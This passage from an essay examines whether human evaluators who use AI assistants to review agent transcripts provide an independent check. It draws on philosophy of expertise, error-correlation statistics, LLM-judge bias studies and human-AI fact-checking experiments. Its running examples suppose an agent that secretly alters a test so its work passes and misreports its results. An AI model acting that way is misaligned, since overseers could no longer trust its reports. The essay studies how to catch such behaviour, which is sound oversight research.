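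### Vicious circles and ordinary dependence

If nobody could rely on a source while checking it, nobody could check their own eyesight. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to compile a track record. For example, if someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the window, you go and look. You could set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photographs. You could point out that people who trust their senses make successful predictions, but somebody has to observe that the predictions came true.

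Alston calls this epistemic circularity and distinguishes it from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Each premise of the track-record argument concerns a particular belief, such as "he believed there was a goldfinch there, and there was". None of them states that perception is reliable. But the person making the argument assumes that it is when she accepts the premises, because she can only check them by using perception.

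He is surprisingly mild about such arguments. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first justifying their trust in their eyes, the premises can be justified, and they can then support the conclusion. But the argument can't persuade somebody who really doubts the source. It also can't give complete reassurance, because a person who demands a justification for every premise soon has to use the conclusion as a premise.

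This leniency is little help to the evaluator. She and her readers are supposed to doubt the assistant, so a circular argument should not persuade them. She can also avoid circularity, which people cannot do with perception. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from it. Perception is plausibly basic, but an assistant is not, as long as somebody can read and understand the transcript. For an evaluator who lacks the skill to do so, the assistant is closer to a basic source, and she needs help from someone who has that skill.

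Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. David James Barnett argues that it is illegitimate to appeal to a questionable source on any matter, not just on its own reliability, so Roxanne shouldn't have believed that the tank was full either. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) defends a more permissive position, on which modest restrictions from the philosophy of science block her argument while still allowing some reasoning of this type. Barnett's stricter view has the uncomfortable consequence that an evaluator with no independent reason to trust her assistant should not use its summaries to describe the agent, even if she never asks the assistant about itself.

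Whichever view is right, it is sensible to apply the rule for scientific instruments here too, that a check may rely on something as long as the check could have shown the source to be wrong.

| Check on a summary | What the check relies on | When it could come out against the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the assistant whether the summary is accurate | The assistant | Only if its second answer differs from its first |
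| Search the transcript for a line the summary quotes | The log and the search program | If the line does not exist, but not if the summary omits a more important one |
| Ask an assistant from another developer | The second assistant and the log | If the two do not share the blind spot |
| Read the whole transcript | The evaluator's competence and the log | If the error is one that she can recognise |

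Even the last check fails if the log is incomplete. But an evaluator who reads the whole transcript is in a far better position than Roxanne, because the evaluator would probably have reached a different result if the summary were faulty.

### The case for trusting experts

People believe many things they can't check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives his own belief in relativity as an example. He doesn't know the mathematics needed to read the books that support it, and he suspects he could never learn it. He argues that his belief is still rational because he has good reasons to believe that physicists have good reasons for theirs. Otherwise, he points out, we would have to say that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members' beliefs are.

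Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on his illness and diagnoses himself will usually do worse than one who defers to a doctor. He can ask other doctors whether his own is any good, but then he is relying on them. Learning that his doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis does not add to the evidence for it. Someone in the chain of trust must have the evidence itself.

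Hardwig's argument shows that an evaluator can reasonably defer to an assistant that reads transcripts better than she does, and she might be right to do so if she only wanted the most probable answer. But her task is to provide a check, and the argument gives no reason to count a deferential verdict as separate from the assistant's. If a second doctor defers to the first doctor's diagnosis, the patient still has only one opinion, even though deferring may be rational.

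It also leaves open whom to trust, since Hardwig thinks a layman can expose only the more obvious quacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He suggests five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose reasonably between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018), he later argued that search algorithms such as Google's are experts too, so his list can plausibly be applied to AI assistants.

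A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but Goldman thinks she can sometimes learn from how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. Such replies from a language model are hardly evidence that it knows the subject.

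Evidence about a source's interests applies better to AI assistants. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. An evaluator can usually find out who made her assistant and whether the same company made the system she is evaluating. But Goldman also points out that a whole field may share a bias, in which case agreement among its members will not reveal it.

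Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. They seem to raise Roxanne's problem again, because a novice who can't judge an expert's answers can't tell how many were right. Goldman replies that a novice may be able to check an answer later, even if she can't check it now. In 2001 an ordinary person could not have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that the system works again after a repair. If an expert repeatedly predicts such things correctly, novices can recognise her expertise without acquiring it themselves.

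An evaluator can build a record of this kind when the assistant's claims have visible consequences. If the assistant predicts that an agent's program will crash on a certain input, she can run the program. But if the assistant fails to flag an altered test and nobody else finds it, the mistake never enters the record, and the assistant looks more reliable than it is. Track records are therefore least informative about the concealed failures that evaluators most want to find.

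### The case against treating AI as another expert

Ortmann argues that dependence on AI in science poses no new problem for social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another. Scientists already trust results they cannot check themselves. According to *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026), Ortmann holds that relying on AI requires only that somebody has established its reliability.

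Messeri and Crockett, whom Heidari and Mohseni cite, are more worried. They warn of illusions of understanding, in which people think they understand something better than they do, and of methodological monocultures, in which a field relies on too narrow a range of methods. Both dangers could arise in AI evaluation. An evaluator who has read 200 clear summaries may feel that she knows how an agent behaves, even if the summaries left out its most important actions. If ten teams use the same assistant, all ten may miss the same thing and be reassured by one another's reports.

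Heidari and Mohseni disagree with Ortmann. They argue that when a scientist relies on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the result, and others can question that person and hold her to account. If no human understands an AI system's output, the community has a gap in its understanding. They say reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding.

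I think their more practical argument is the stronger one for evaluation. They point out that an AI system's past accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy in new domains, and that confirming it requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked. Ortmann could accept this, since he requires established reliability. But evaluators are among the people who have to establish it. A chemist can perhaps leave that work to others, but an evaluator who leaves it to her assistant is, like Roxanne, using a source to confirm its own reliability.

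The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that errors of trust compound in fields where only an expert can recognise expertise. This can happen through a process that Goldman describes and Philip Kitcher calls calibration. A scientist judges a colleague's authority by comparing his opinions with her own, then uses the opinions of colleagues she has approved to judge others. This works well if her own opinions are sound, but otherwise she will favour colleagues who share her mistakes, and they will lead her to others who share them too.

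Suppose an evaluator labels 100 transcripts as deceptive or not, gets 20 wrong, and then chooses between two assistants by how often their labels match hers. A flawless assistant matches her on 80, and one that makes all the same mistakes matches her on 100, so she picks the second. If she later uses it to look for errors in her labels, it will confirm all 20. A mechanic who misunderstands engines eventually has a car that won't start, but an evaluator who misunderstands deception gets no such clear sign of her mistake. The problem resembles the experimenter's regress, in which physicists needed the right answer to recognise a good detector. She can avoid this circularity by testing the assistant where there is an outside standard, such as whether a program runs, though success there is only indirect evidence that the assistant can recognise deception.

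### A second opinion that adds nothing

Goldman's remaining suggestion is to see how many other experts agree, though he warns that numbers can mislead. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are just as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling them.

He shows why with the ratio that measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. Let H be the claim that a run is clean, X the event that the assistant judges it clean, and Y the event that the evaluator agrees. Then:

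P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the weight of the assistant's verdict, and the second is what the evaluator's agreement adds. If she is as likely to agree when the assistant is wrong as when it is right, the second bracket equals 1, so her agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

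A non-discriminating reflector need not agree with its source every time. Suppose the assistant judges 90 percent of clean runs to be clean, but also 30 percent of altered ones, so its "clean" verdict has a weight of 3. The evaluator accepts 80 percent of these verdicts, whether they are true or false. The combined weight is still 3 × (0.8 / 0.8) = 3. She overrules one "clean" verdict in five, so someone who counted might well call her independent. Zach Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, gives a purer example, in which a student rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. His answers differ from hers about one time in six but add no information to hers.

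High agreement, however, doesn't prove that one judge is copying the other. If two people each answer five out of six yes-or-no questions correctly, they must agree on at least two thirds of them, even if they have never met. The test for copying is whether the second person would still have agreed if the first had been wrong.

### Lackey's objection and the evaluator who asks for reasons

Jennifer Lackey objects that dependence is the wrong thing to blame. Barnett explains her argument with the example of a logic exam. You don't know the answer to a question, so you look at what three equally good students have written. Anna has one answer and Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Most people would say Chad's answer shouldn't count.

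Lackey replies that the weight of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. If he worked through Beth's answer before accepting it, or at least considered whether she was reliable, Lackey calls his dependence autonomous and thinks his agreement carries some weight. If he copied blindly, his agreement adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to his irrational way of forming beliefs. On her view, we never need a principle that dependent opinions don't count, at least among people who are equally well informed and equally rational.

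This seems to favour an evaluator who examines an assistant's reasons before agreeing with it. She got her view from the assistant but used her own judgement in accepting it.

Barnett replies that Chad's double-checking adds support only if it could have changed his answer. If we know that Chad always looks over what he copies but never alters it, his agreement adds no more support than blind copying would. If he finds and corrects half of Beth's mistakes, his agreement does add support, because he might have disagreed. Checking Beth's general reliability counts too, but it is evidence about Beth, and would be just as good if Chad fell ill and missed the exam.

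He also gives a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90 percent of the time, and they never misapply it. Dawn uses an equally reliable method based on its head movements. If she says female and the millions say male, the chicken is equally likely to be either, because the millions were certain to agree with one another. I think this defeats Lackey's claim that we can do without a principle about dependence. It also raises a problem for a team of evaluators who each work alone and conscientiously but all use the categories that one assistant proposed.

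The disagreement with Goldman is smaller than it looks, since he never required a second believer to start from scratch. He allows that her agreement adds evidence if she listens to the first believer's reasons and considers objections the first believer overlooked, so that she could have rejected a false conclusion. An evaluator who examines an assistant's reasons can therefore provide a real check, but whether she does depends on how she examines them.

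Suppose the assistant judges that an agent reported its work honestly, citing the match between the agent's final message and the test results. The evaluator checks the transcript and confirms that they match. But they would also match if the agent had altered the test to make it pass, and she would still have agreed with the verdict. For her agreement to carry any weight, she needs to look for something that would differ if the verdict were false, such as a change to the test file. The assistant's reasons may not suggest this check, so she may have to think of it herself or get the idea from someone else.

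Checking whether an explanation makes sense is even weaker, because an assistant can write a sensible explanation for a false verdict. If an evaluator tests the assistant thoroughly beforehand and then accepts its verdicts on 200 runs, she has good evidence about the assistant, but her agreement does not add a second opinion on any of the runs.

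## How shared errors reduce the value of a second check

A second check is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one missed. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 20 percent of the faults that got past the first, so 4 percent of all faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second check catches nothing new, and 20 percent still get past both.

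Statisticians measure where a pair lies between these extremes with the coefficient φ (phi), a standard measure of error correlation. When both checkers have the same miss rate:

φ = [P(both miss) − p²] / [p − p²]

The top of the fraction is the excess of shared misses over chance. The bottom is the largest possible excess, because two checkers can't both miss faults more often than one of them does. Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

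P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

| φ | Faults both miss (of 100) | Faults the second catches (of the 20 the first missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.41 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.60 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The two middle values of φ come from an experiment on AI-assisted rating. When φ is 0.60, the second checker misses 68 percent of the faults that got past the first, although she misses only 20 percent of faults overall. Someone who caught just 32 percent of faults would be equally useful as the second checker if their misses were unrelated to the first checker's. A less skilled person who reads the raw transcripts may therefore be a better second checker than an expert who works from the same summaries as the first.

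Adding more checkers may not help much. For example, φ is 0.60 if every checker misses the same 13 percent of faults and independently misses about 8 percent of the others. Two such checkers together miss 13.6 percent of faults, and ten still miss 13 percent. But φ can be negative if two checkers divide the work so that each looks where the other is weak. If each misses 20 percent of faults and φ is −0.25, the two together catch every fault.

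For unequal error rates p₁ and p₂, the joint error rate is p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). In the invented example of the system that answered 100 questions, φ between the evaluator's errors and the system's was about 0.13 when she worked alone and 0.68 when she used the assistant.

### How overlap limits what two opinions can add

Two judges may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. Kong and colleagues model a person answering a yes-or-no question with an AI's help. The person and the AI each have a set of clues, and a log-likelihood ratio, ℓ, measures the strength of each set. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable the clues are if the answer is yes than if it is no. Positive values favour yes, negative values favour no, and the values for separate pieces of evidence add together.

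Capability, τ, measures how informative a judge's clues are. On average ℓ points towards the truth by τ, but it varies from question to question with a standard deviation of √(2τ). The judge is right whenever ℓ points the right way. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives √(τ/2), so a judge working alone has an accuracy of

Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An accuracy of 75 percent corresponds to a τ of about 0.91.

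Now suppose the person and the AI are equally capable and she combines their evidence as well as possible. Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that she already holds. The two ratios together point towards the truth by 2τ on average, but their standard deviation is 2√(τ(1 + λ)), which grows with overlap because errors in the shared clues no longer cancel out. Their joint accuracy is

Φ(√(τ/(1 + λ)))

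If two evaluators are each right 75 percent of the time, their combined judgment is right about 83 percent of the time when they share no clues, 78 percent when they share half, and 75.5 percent when they share nine tenths. In the last case, the second opinion adds about one correct answer in 200.

In this symmetric case, a person who ignores the overlap loses no accuracy. She adds the two ratios but does not divide the sum by 1 + λ, as she should. The division never changes which answer is favoured, but without it she overstates the log-odds by a factor of 1 + λ and is too confident. Suppose half of the clues are shared and the correct odds are 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Her log-odds are 1.5 times the correct value, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89 percent. An evaluator who stops investigating once she is 85 percent sure would stop too early.

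Using a better AI doesn't necessarily reduce overlap. Kong and colleagues show that if an AI becomes more capable by drawing more clues at random from a fixed pool, its expected overlap with a given person stays the same. Someone who knows 30 of the pool's 100 clues can expect to know 30 percent of the AI's clues, whether the AI has 10 or 50. Real models don't acquire evidence at random, so a developer could reduce overlap by training an assistant to find what its users tend to miss.

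### When a more capable AI makes people less accurate

Kong and colleagues describe people's behaviour with two more quantities. Awareness is how much of the true overlap a person takes into account, from none to all of it. Trust, β, is the weight she gives the AI's evidence relative to the weight she would give it if she took it at face value. Someone with full awareness and a trust of 1 combines the evidence optimally, and on average an AI's advice can't make her less accurate. Someone who ignores overlap altogether decides by the sign of ℓ(person) + βℓ(AI), and the AI can then harm her accuracy if

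λ > 1 − β/2

and it is still weak compared with her. At full trust, overlap has to exceed one half. The harm comes from double-counting. If the AI has ten clues and she already knows nine of them, adding its evidence to hers doubles the weight of those nine relative to her other clues, while giving her only one new clue in return.

Suppose a person is right 75 percent of the time, trusts the AI fully, and ignores an overlap of nine tenths. As the AI's own accuracy rises from 50 to 64 percent, her accuracy with its help falls from 75 to about 74 percent. The two together do better than either alone only when the AI's accuracy is between about 73 and 76 percent. Above that range, the AI does better alone.

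The loss in this example is under one percentage point, but it is larger when trust is too high. With a trust of 2, the same person's accuracy can fall to about 72 percent. Low trust protects her from a weak AI with redundant evidence, but it makes her waste a strong AI's evidence.

### What workers did in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues fitted the model to ChatBench, a study in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b as an assistant. They included only workers who recorded their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's response, and only questions on which the AI recommended a definite option. This left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

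These workers answered 61 percent of questions correctly on their own and 82 percent with an AI. Those using GPT-4o got 85.1 percent right, but GPT-4o alone got 88.4 percent right on the same questions. Those using Llama got 79.5 percent right, compared with 78.7 percent for Llama alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People gave GPT-4o too little weight, although the usual worry is over-reliance. Their estimated trust was 0.285, meaning they gave its information a little more than a quarter of the optimal weight. They still adopted its answer about 70 percent of the time when it disagreed with them. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that followed GPT-4o on 92 percent of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7 percent.

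The same method lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with Llama. The simulated rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual success on the question, whereas the workers could read the answer and judge its reasoning, so some of their caution was good judgement. Kong and colleagues also calculated the strength of the AI's evidence from its success in up to 50 attempts at each question, which the workers never saw. Someone who reads a single answer can't know that the AI always gets that question right, so part of the apparent undertrust may come from missing information. The estimate also ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the analysis handles questions that the AI always or never gets right.

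ChatBench provides little evidence about double-counting. The data rule out complete neglect of overlap, but one method put awareness of it at about 0.3 and another at 1. The preferred estimates of overlap were only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. Overlap was highest in mathematics and almost absent in moral reasoning. At a trust of 0.285, a weak AI would do harm only if overlap exceeded 0.86, so these workers were never in the situation where the model predicts harm.

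### When an AI is the thing being judged

The ChatBench workers used an AI to answer questions, whereas evaluators of an AI judge whether its output is faulty. An assistant's capability is an average over all items, so it can hide weakness on the runs where the agent concealed an altered test. Greater trust in the assistant may then raise total accuracy but lower the number of faults caught, as in the invented case of the 100 answers.

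The ChatBench workers also formed an opinion before they saw the AI's. An evaluator who has read only an assistant's summary may hold no clue that the assistant lacks. For a person who combines the evidence optimally, the weight on her own evidence is

(τ(person) − λτ(AI)) / (τ(person) − λ²τ(AI))

Suppose the assistant has ten equally informative clues and the evaluator has five, all of which the assistant also has. Then λ is one half and her capability is half of the assistant's, so the numerator is zero. She is most accurate when she ignores her own opinion and repeats the assistant's verdict, so her check adds nothing even if she is often right.

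The basic model makes yes and no equally likely, but faults are usually rare. Kong and colleagues prove that if a person who neglects overlap gains nothing from an AI at even odds, she gains nothing at any other odds either, so the problem remains when faults are rare. However, they measure accuracy, which treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. An evaluator of a dangerous system may reasonably prefer several false alarms to one missed fault. The low trust that somewhat reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o's users could therefore be worthwhile for her, provided she has evidence of her own.

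### When repeating one check beats adding another

In the early 2000s the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that, when instruments may be unreliable, an evaluator should not always prefer a second instrument to a second reading from the first.

In a simple version of their model, a reliable instrument gives a positive report exactly when the hypothesis is true. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. Each instrument has a probability r of being reliable. The weight of two positive reports, the ratio in Goldman's formula, is then:

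One instrument used twice: 1 + r / [(1 − r)a²]

Two instruments used once each: (1 + r / [(1 − r)a])²

If each instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable (r = 0.2), and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20 percent of the time (a = 0.2), two positive reports have a weight of 7.25 when they come from one instrument and about 5.06 when they come from two. Starting from even odds, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 88 percent with one instrument and 84 percent with two. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports in a row only 4 percent of the time, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument is reliable. The probability that it is reliable rises from 20 to 76 percent, compared with only 46 percent for each of two separate instruments.

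Repeating the test with the same instrument is better here than using a second instrument whenever 2a + r/(1 − r) is less than 1. That can happen only if people have good reason to distrust the instruments and the instruments seldom give a positive report by accident. If a is 0.5 instead, the weights are 2 and 2.25, and the second instrument is the better choice.

The result also depends on an unreliable instrument giving a fresh random report each time. A language model that misreads a transcript once may well misread it the same way again. If an unreliable assistant always repeats its first answer, two positive reports from the same assistant have a weight of 2.25, the same as one report. The argument therefore gives little support for asking the same assistant about the same transcript again. Testing one assistant on many different transcripts with known faults is closer to the case Bovens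 and Hartmann had in mind, because the evaluator then has a real chance of finding out that an assistant is unreliable.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

The two instruments in that calculation were independent, but AI models from different companies often aren't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33 percent. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

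This 60 percent is the share of joint errors on which the answers match. It is not a φ of 0.60, because φ depends on how often joint errors happen. Random choice is also a low standard, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, human or machine.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these connections. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An evaluator who chose these models as unrelated assistants would have gained little more than by consulting one of them twice, so using models from several suppliers does not guarantee independence.

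Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion with a measure closer to φ. They start from the fact that two independent models with 90 percent accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance alone. An older measure, error consistency, removes this effect:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

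Here two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, and if they have equal accuracy, the result equals φ. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives every option. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

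The trend was nearly as strong on easy questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain it. Errors in the answer key could explain part of it, since two models that both correctly answer a wrongly marked question will count as sharing a mistake. Both studies also rely on multiple-choice tests and on models up to early 2025, so they can't show whether much more capable models have converged further, or whether models that share errors on exam questions also overlook the same events in an agent's transcript.

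### What shared errors do to an AI judge

An AI judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer. If the judge and the evaluated system make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges consequently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge can't credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. The distortion varies between pairs of judge and evaluated model, so Kim and colleagues advise measuring it for each pair on questions with known answers.

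Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges on written answers from 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The study could not establish that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody has a way to make one model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is.

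The extreme case is a judge that scores its own answers. A tendency to rate them too highly is called self-preference bias, but it is hard to measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that a judge may give its own answers higher scores simply because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code. They found that stronger models preferred their own answers mainly because those answers were better.

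Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two explanations by building pairs of answers of equal quality, so that any systematic preference within a pair would be bias. Across 20 models, capability was often unrelated to bias, and sometimes the more capable models were more biased. This is compatible with the finding on mathematics and code, because a strong model can be right most of the times it prefers its own answer and still favour that answer when the alternative is just as good. However, Yang and colleagues matched the pairs without human judgements of quality, so their result depends on how accurate the matching was.

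Having the judge score several aspects of an answer separately reduced the bias by only 31.5 percent on average. Hiding the author's name is not enough either, because leading models can recognize their own answers without a label, as Mahbub and Feng explain in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*.

Kim and colleagues' advice to test judges on known answers is harder to follow when the answers are open-ended, because somebody has to rate them first. In healthcare, according to *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, human experts are still the gold standard for deciding whether AI-generated answers are accurate, empathetic and suited to their context, but their ratings are expensive and inconsistent. If an evaluator replaces the experts with several AI judges that share a blind spot, the judges may all agree, and adding more of them would make her more confident without helping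 her find the blind spot.

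## Experiments that show raters an AI's verdict, reasons or evidence

Researchers can measure how an AI assistant affects people's mistakes by using items whose correct answers they already know. They ask some people to judge the items alone and others to judge them with the assistant, then score both groups. Depending on the experiment, the assistant might show only a verdict, a page of reasoning, or a few quotations with no conclusion.

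### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Total accuracy can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, as in the invented case of the 100 answers, because it averages two separate results:

overall accuracy = (share of items the AI gets right × people's accuracy on those) + (share the AI gets wrong × people's accuracy on those)

If an assistant draws people towards its own answers, whether their overall accuracy rises depends largely on how often the AI was right in that experiment. People can also under-rely on an AI, answering wrongly when it had the right answer, as the ChatBench workers did with GPT-4o. The same group often over-relies on the AI for some questions and under-relies on it for others.

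Much of the older evidence is aggregate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

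Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone. The agents may have missed papers or misread results. Vaccaro and colleagues audited only 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had a model from another developer check the agents' work, but they concede that it might make similar errors.

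These averages help someone decide whether to give people an assistant, but they don't measure how many of the AI's mistakes those people caught.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims. They compared help from a language model, which explained whether a claim was true, with help from a search engine, which returned passages to read. The workers relied too much on wrong explanations, and the researchers concluded that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages. Because a model's explanation and a page of search results differ in many ways, the experiment did not show which part of an assistant's output causes this over-reliance.

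### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built one assistant and varied how much of its output people could see. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the answer key.

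The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant passages word for word, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict.

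The assistant alone was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, while individual crowdworkers averaged 75.1 percent. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5 percent of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues concentrated on these 280 because human judgement had the most to add there.

They divided crowdworkers into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no assistant. The others saw search results alone, search results with the selected quotations, or various combinations of quotations, reasons, verdict and confidence, and one group saw a case for each of the two possible verdicts. Everyone could also search the web. Three of the ten groups show the main pattern on the 280 sentences:

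| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasons and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Jain and colleagues give the 45 percent only as a bar in a chart, but it follows from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasons and verdict did best when the AI was right, but far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a small overall gain that was not statistically significant. Quotations without a conclusion helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. This was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy.

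The finding of no detectable harm doesn't rule out a small one, because the AI was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences and a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The split between right and wrong is also based on the AI's final verdict. On some of the sentences it misjudged, the AI may have found good quotations but drawn the wrong conclusion from them, so a rater who saw only the quotations could do better than the AI.

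Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with a confidence score and no reasons. When they saw the verdict alone, or reasons without a verdict, they were less accurate on the AI's mistakes than unaided raters, but the differences were not statistically significant. These results don't establish that showing a verdict alone is safe. The largest non-significant drop in accuracy was almost as big as the significant drop from a verdict with confidence, so the difference between the two may be mostly due to chance.

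Search results without selected quotations seem to have neither helped nor hurt raters. The two opposing cases, which took up twice as much text as any other display, also seem to have had no effect, possibly because raters ignored them.

Some raters followed the AI when it was wrong, despite repeated warnings. Jain and colleagues told them in advance that the assistant was still learning and that they should be critical of it. Every display also carried a notice that it could be misleading, and the verdict came with the words "could be incorrect".

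The table also shows how much the choice of items affects which display looks best. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time and raters kept the same accuracies, those who saw reasons and a verdict would score about 82 percent overall, and those who saw only quotations about 78 percent. The two groups would score the same if the AI were right about 74 percent of the time. Above that point, raters who see reasons and a verdict are more accurate overall, but they catch only 45 of every 100 AI mistakes, compared with 64 for those who see only quotations. This may be why the 2026 meta-analysis associates explanations with larger gains over people working alone. When the AI is mostly accurate, participants can show such a gain while missing more of its mistakes.

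Jain and colleagues then divided the sentences between AI and people, accepting the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62 percent and letting a majority of raters decide the other 280. The combined system was right on 91.3 percent of all the sentences when raters saw the quotations and 89.3 percent when they were unaided, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because they chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, and some of these raters had practised in earlier rounds.

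This arrangement has a serious gap as a check on the AI, because no person reviews the sentences on which the AI is confident. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those mistakes were among the 280 sentences that people judged. The other 125 or so would go unreviewed. An evaluator who lets an assistant decide which transcripts need human attention would miss the assistant's confident mistakes in the same way.

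### What practice and pay changed

The same pool of raters kept checking facts, for Jain and colleagues and for other teams, and they improved. In a later round, unaided raters were right on 74.1 percent of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3 percent. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, with quotations, reasons, verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent.

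A likely explanation is that skilled raters have less to learn from an assistant and more correct judgements for it to overturn. The 2024 meta-analysis found gains from combining people and AI where people were better than the AI, but here the benefit disappeared when the raters' lead over the AI on these sentences grew. However, the later round was less well controlled than the earlier one because people could take part under more than one display.

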